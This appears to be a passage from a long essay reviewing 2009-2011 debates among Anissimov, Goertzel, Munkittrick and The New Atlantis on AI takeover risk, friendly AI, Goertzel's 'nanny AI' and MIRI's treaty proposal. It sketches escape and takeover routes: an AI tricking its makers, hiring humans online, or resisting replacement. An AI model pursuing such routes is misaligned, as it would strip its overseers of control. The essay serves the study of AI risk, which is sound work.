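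Suppose a model is trained on thousands of examples to refuse requests for help with fraud. It might learn to be honest in general, or it might learn only to refuse requests that resemble the examples. Its answers in training would look the same either way, and the difference would appear only in a situation the trainers had not thought of.

A weaker version of Anissimov's claim therefore still holds. The hard work now is training a model that already knows what morality requires, and testing it in situations unlike those in training. Without any of this work, good behaviour would depend largely on luck.

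### An AI without hands

Munkittrick disputed the claim about power rather than the one about morality. He asked how an AGI would *do* the things people said it would, such as remove the atmosphere. His example was Skynet, the military AI that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films. It can do so only because its makers connect it directly to the missiles and give it an army of robots. On a closed network, it would have stayed trapped. Munkittrick also did not believe that an AI could trick its way out, since very clever scientists would have to be "conned by an AGI they helped to program". Even if a few of them freed it, he argued, they could not give it an economy that runs without human labour.

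The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Munkittrick was a programme director, republished the article, and its readers argued with him at length. Munkittrick answered that an AI would lack materials, because mining depends on human labour. He said it would also lack machinery it could control, because cars at the time could not steer or refuel themselves, and a secure supply of electricity, because people can disconnect a power station. He added that an AI that launched the world's nuclear weapons would destroy the infrastructure that kept it running.

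The best reply was that an AI could make money online and pay people to do physical work for it. Another reader cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs, which had neither bodies nor ill will, helped push the Dow Jones share index down about 700 points within minutes. A third doubted that anyone would try to confine a developing AGI, because its makers would want useful results as soon as possible.

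This last prediction has held up. Companies now routinely connect AI agents to the internet and to their customers' computers, because agents can do little work without that access. A closed network is no safeguard if developers choose not to use one, but Munkittrick's point about the physical economy is stronger. An agent loose on a network still cannot mine iron ore, and as long as it depends on people to run mines and power stations, it has a practical reason to keep them alive.

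That protection lasts only until machines can do the same jobs. Munkittrick conceded that a world full of networked robots would pose "a different kind of threat", but said such a world was a long way off. He believed Anissimov's case required a hard takeoff. One reader answered that if an AI's goals conflicted with ours, it did not matter whether it took days or years to become powerful. The conflict would be dangerous at either speed, although years would give people more chances to notice it and respond.

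### Possible or likely

Goertzel's most general objection was that pointing out that something frightening is possible "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". In his reconstruction of the argument, an AGI without provable friendliness will *probably* have a hard takeoff, which will *probably* produce an AI that has no place for people. Goertzel gave no numbers, but if each step were 70 per cent likely, the probabilities would multiply, as in Nielsen's calculation, to give 49 per cent. That is enough to justify Anissimov's alarm, but it is well short of "highly likely". Goertzel repeated the complaint in a later paper, *Superintelligence*, and added that people often treat the dangers of one design, an AI that maximises a reward, as dangers of AI in general.

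He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction. He also thought delay would harm people, because advanced AI could cure diseases that were killing people every day. He therefore wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics by experiment, and decide what to do next once they had a tested theory. Researchers can now run such experiments on language models far more capable than anything available in 2011.

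Nate Soares of MIRI gives a reason to be careful with the results of such experiments in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He suggests that an observer of early humans would have concluded that evolution had made them very good at surviving and reproducing, since they ate roughly what they needed. Their enthusiasm for honeycomb might have been the only hint of trouble. The taste for sugar became a serious problem much later, when people were clever enough to make as much sweet food as they liked. An AI's goals might likewise seem right until it had the power to pursue them further. The analogy is imperfect because AI developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately put a model in unusual situations and retrain it if it behaves badly, but they still have to guess which situations would reveal the problem.

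## Friendly AI as the remedy, and the appeal to readers

Anissimov wanted researchers to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built an unfriendly one, rather than stop work on AI. He asked his readers to help. The institute had the same aim. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur but wanted to "make its consequences good rather than bad". They added that if the outcome were certain in advance, "there would be no point in trying to intervene".

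### One cause above the others

Anissimov ranked technologies by how much they contributed to friendly or unfriendly superintelligence, which left little room for other causes. The Futurismic reader who asked about a cure for AIDS had noticed this. Anissimov joined that discussion in March 2009 but did not defend his remark about decoration. He told Stross that he was not counting on a Singularity, and added that any gaps in the engineering only made the cause "worthy of more investigation and development, not less".

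A project with poor odds can be worth attempting if enough depends on it, but ranking it above every other cause requires some idea of how poor the odds are. Nobody in 2009 could say whether friendly AI research would lower the risk of extinction by something closer to one in a million or one in a billion. In a world of seven billion people, a reduction of one in a million would save 7,000 lives on average, while one in a billion would save seven, fewer than many hospitals save in a month.

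By August, Anissimov sounded more confident. On the blog Amor Mundi (2009), Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, quoted the new post, in which Anissimov embraced "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance" as goals and called them "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing and did not blow itself up. Nobody could guarantee them within a lifetime, Anissimov wrote, "but why not try?" Carrico replied that these were articles of faith, not goals, and that hearing that medicine will one day let people live for thousands of years doesn't help anyone working on a particular disease or software fault.

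Carrico was right about the slogans, which don't suggest any experiments. Friendly AI is a more definite problem, because someone has to work out how a machine's goals could stay good after it rewrites itself. But "inevitable" was a poor word for an appeal for help, because help isn't needed if the outcome will happen anyway.

### Five per cent of income

In June 2011 Anissimov asked readers to support the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network. A year earlier, the Lifeboat Foundation had described the network as a group for people who wanted relatively well-paid jobs so they could give much of their income to organisations such as the Singularity Institute and the foundation itself. Members would advise one another about careers. For example, someone at a large company might tell a newcomer how to get hired there.

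The New Atlantis followed Accelerating Future closely on its blog, Futurisms, and reported the appeal. Anissimov invited readers to join "an elite group of far-sighted individuals" by giving at least 5 per cent of their income, or $3,000 a year for someone earning $60,000. Those who wished to "make their lives actually mean something" could find a job through the network. Anissimov was employed by one of the likely recipients and had raised money for another, so readers had good reason to ask how much their donations would reduce the risk. In the quoted passages, he flatters donors instead of answering that question. One commenter compared him to Harold Camping, a radio preacher who had predicted Judgment Day for that May.

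Futurisms was more tolerant. Its writer thought people "might as well put their money where their mouths are", as interest groups do in any democracy.

### "Governments are not going to stop us"

A day later, Anissimov was less tolerant in his reply to Stross's essay, which had suggested that society might have reasons to restrict AI research. He wrote that he and his allies would do "whatever it takes, within reason" to get a good Singularity, that governments would not stop them, and that if one country shut them down, they would move to another.

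Futurisms compared this to Marx's communism, a goal that nobody could describe but everybody had to reach. The writer argued that if the goal is necessary, what counts as "within reason" depends on the goal, and the phrase soon means "by any means necessary". The writer called this reasoning "the logic of crusading totalitarianism".

A threat to move abroad is weak evidence for that conclusion, since such threats are legal and companies make them all the time. Still, Anissimov did not say what would be unreasonable, and his ranking of causes makes the omission worse. If everything except superintelligence is decoration, it is hard to see which ordinary consideration could outweigh it. Yudkowsky had used the communists to warn AI programmers that sincere people can do great harm, and the warning applies equally to a movement.

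It can also be consistent to call superintelligence the single biggest threat to humanity and still want to build it. Suppose that other groups will certainly build one, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and that a careful team could cut that chance to 40 per cent if it finished first. If the team has an even chance of finishing first, its attempt lowers the overall risk from 80 to 60 per cent, so the team should try.

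But a complete government ban on the work would also bring the risk down to 60 per cent if it had only a one-in-four chance of holding, and a ban with better odds would be safer than the careful team. This calculation leaves out the good that a friendly AI might do, which Anissimov would have counted heavily. Even so, his position depends on bans being very unlikely to work, and researchers who move abroad to escape a ban make it less likely to succeed.

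Futurisms doubted that Anissimov's warnings affected what he wanted. In his post "Security is Paramount", he had written that people looking back on this century would care less about the fun they had than about whether "the most important transition in history went well" for the weak. Yet The New Atlantis pointed out that he never considered that the whole project might be a mistake. It also recalled that he had once written a post cheering the idea of deliberately warming the planet. He deleted it only after someone pointed out that warming might release methane locked in ice and so run out of control.

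The journal went further and called the cautious transhumanists, Yudkowsky and Bostrom among them, "a sort of disinformation campaign", because their existence let everyone else assume that somebody was taking care of the risks. It offered no evidence that they intended to mislead anyone. Later events gave more support to its suspicion that the warnings would not slow anyone down. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, partly by getting people interested in it.

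### Malware and guarantees

Around March 2011, malware infected the server that hosted Accelerating Future, and Google began warning visitors away. Futurisms reported this with delight. In a comment published by The New Atlantis, Anissimov protested that he always stressed that technology fails, and that "only transhumanism" drew attention to the technologies whose failure could mean extinction. Another commenter replied that engineers draw attention to possible failures all the time.

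The serious argument came in a later post by someone who had studied AI, computer security and software verification. The writer thought that anyone who knew the basics would laugh at the idea of highly complex software "guaranteed to behave in any particular way", let alone in a way as sophisticated as being friendly. The New Atlantis observed that people could not even keep malware off a simple blog, and Anissimov had admitted he knew nothing about how viruses come about.

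This is a strong objection to friendly AI as a remedy, but it supports Anissimov's warning. If nobody can guarantee what complex software will do, a superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it. One of the journal's readers had already called the malware "an illustration of his worries" rather than an irony.

The objection is also slightly too strong, because guarantees are possible for some software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a mathematical proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, did exactly what its specification required. But the proof needed an exact specification, and nobody has one for friendliness.

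The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* explains why friendly AI would be so hard to program. Yudkowsky had defined a friendly being, roughly, as one that does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of their personal environment. In one example, such a robot is babysitting a child who asks for ice cream. Ice cream causes none of those harms directly, but too much is unhealthy, and the child may not have had dinner or may be very sad. If the child wants to climb a tree, the robot has to weigh the risk of a broken arm against the value of learning to take risks. The essay concludes that to guarantee the right answer every time, programmers "would first have to solve all of ethics".

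Human babysitters manage without having solved ethics because parents do not demand a guarantee. Parents accept occasional mistakes and replace a bad babysitter. An AI developer could do the same with a weak system. But one bad mistake by a superintelligence that resists replacement might be permanent, so the institute wanted much more certainty than parents do.

The New Atlantis reported a different doubt from Aaron Saenz, a writer at the website Singularity Hub, who did not believe that human intelligence could restrain a machine able to learn and change its own programming. Yudkowsky would have agreed. He wanted to create "a Friendly will" instead of controlling an unfriendly one, so that the machine would have no wish to escape. That answers Saenz's point about restraint, but the designers still have to get the will right before the machine starts rewriting itself.

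### Goertzel's nanny

Goertzel thought that a friendly superintelligence was too hard to build in time. His alternative was a "nanny AI", a limited AI guardian that would protect humanity and hold back more dangerous technology while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described it in some detail. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it with goals such as these:

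- to leave its own goals alone, and not to raise its own intelligence quickly
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance
- to listen to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misunderstood its goals
- to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

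The case for building an AI nanny begins with the claim that nobody can halt technological progress. If the United States stopped work on AI, Goertzel argued, China and Russia would treat that as an opportunity. Small groups could do more and more damage with less money and skill, and human agencies would be too slow to stop them. A permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable even if it were possible. Finally, a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

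Anissimov and his allies disputed that last premise. In the H+ Magazine interview of April 2011, Goertzel said he was sure he could design a nanny AI that worked properly, and Anissimov challenged him on it. That August, *LINK* (Althaus, 2011) opened a LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay. Nesov, the commenter who had corrected the argument about trade, thought a nanny "even harder" than friendly AI, because the usual difficulties applied and the designers also had to specify one particular wish. According to *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, Muehlhauser and the researcher Anna Salamon also objected that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of friendly AI first.

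Goertzel reasonably considered keeping an AI's goals intact through redesign one of the hardest parts of Yudkowsky's plan, and a nanny that does not redesign itself avoids that problem. But its designers would still have to state its goals correctly. Suppose a laboratory is developing a gene therapy that could also be used as a weapon. Before closing the laboratory, the nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of a treatment they had never heard of. If it predicted wrongly, nobody could overrule it, because it would control the cameras and the robots.

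Goertzel admitted that this was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and that the nanny might misunderstand even its instruction to listen. He also suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That stretches the meaning of "limited" and puts the nanny very close to the superintelligence it was supposed to postpone.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) took a more modest approach in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They thought a guarantee of friendliness was unlikely, but that developers could try to improve the odds instead of throttling research or plunging ahead recklessly. This is closer to what AI companies do now, though the improved odds may still be poor.

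### Analogies, lists and quarrels

Anissimov explained technical ideas through ranked lists and easy-to-follow comparisons, such as birds and aeroplanes or Hitler and Gandhi. He also argued with people in public. The reply on nanotechnology that Wood had praised was to Richard Jones, who had written in an engineering magazine. Discover and Forbes both published articles attacking Anissimov's views. These disputes brought him readers he might not otherwise have had.

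Publicity helped the cause. In an interview published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, said the institute's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out that the problem of friendly AI existed. He had found that AI developers were not necessarily aware of it. He was speaking of the institute, not the blog, but the blog was mainly devoted to explaining the problem to outsiders.

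The comparisons were less effective at showing how sure anyone should be. "Hitler or Gandhi", for example, makes choosing an AI's goals sound like picking a name from a list. A reader could be convinced of the danger and still not know what work friendly AI researchers did.

Anissimov's tone also drew criticism. In his 2009 reply to Stross, he added that Stross's novel *Accelerando* "sucked" and read like 2005 copied into space. A Futurismic reader called this "cheap and small-minded", and Anissimov promised to "try to be nicer in the future". Stross answered that he had based the book on discussions from the early 1990s, so he would take the comparison with 2005 as a successful prediction.

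That November Anissimov approvingly quoted a claim that "all prominent anti-transhumanists" were religious, naming Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Bill McKibben. He added that such critics wanted immortality as much as he did but expected to get it by magic. The New Atlantis replied that calling an argument religious does not refute it, and that none of its bloggers had made the arguments he attributed to them. In the comments Anissimov conceded that his post was not a refutation, but he still assumed the bloggers were religious. Three months earlier, Carrico had dismissed Anissimov's own views as faith, though neither accusation shows whether a superintelligence is possible or safe.

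Yudkowsky joined in and challenged the journal to name one paper from its side that engaged with advanced transhumanist writing. The editors named several by their colleague Charles Rubin. "Okay, that 2008 book chapter seems reasonably engaged," Yudkowsky wrote. Although the quarrels were often rude, Anissimov later credited Futurisms, and an essay of Rubin's in particular, with making him see a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking, as The New Atlantis reported.

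### MIRI now wants governments to stop it

In 2011 MIRI's media director told governments that they could not stop the project. MIRI now asks governments to stop everyone from developing smarter-than-human AI, and expects human extinction by default if they do not. Its *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

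Anissimov would have recognised the danger, but MIRI no longer shares his expectation that a careful team would do much better than a careless one. If the careful team in the example above also has an 80 per cent chance of disaster, its finishing first does not reduce the risk, and a ban with any chance of holding is an improvement.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an example of such a ban for MIRI. It would stop dangerous advances but allow continued use of today's safe applications. States would limit the scale of AI training, restrict some kinds of research and verify each other's compliance. The ban would last only until development could proceed without the risks. Like Goertzel, MIRI wants to gain time, but through a treaty enforced by people rather than a machine that watches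 them.

Anissimov's threat to move to another country shows why the agreement has to be international. Moving is harder now than in 2011, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which inspectors can find more easily than a few programmers with laptops. Cheaper training methods would weaken that advantage. In the version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say that their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. Goertzel's prediction about China and Russia was also about political will, and no treaty has yet proved it wrong.
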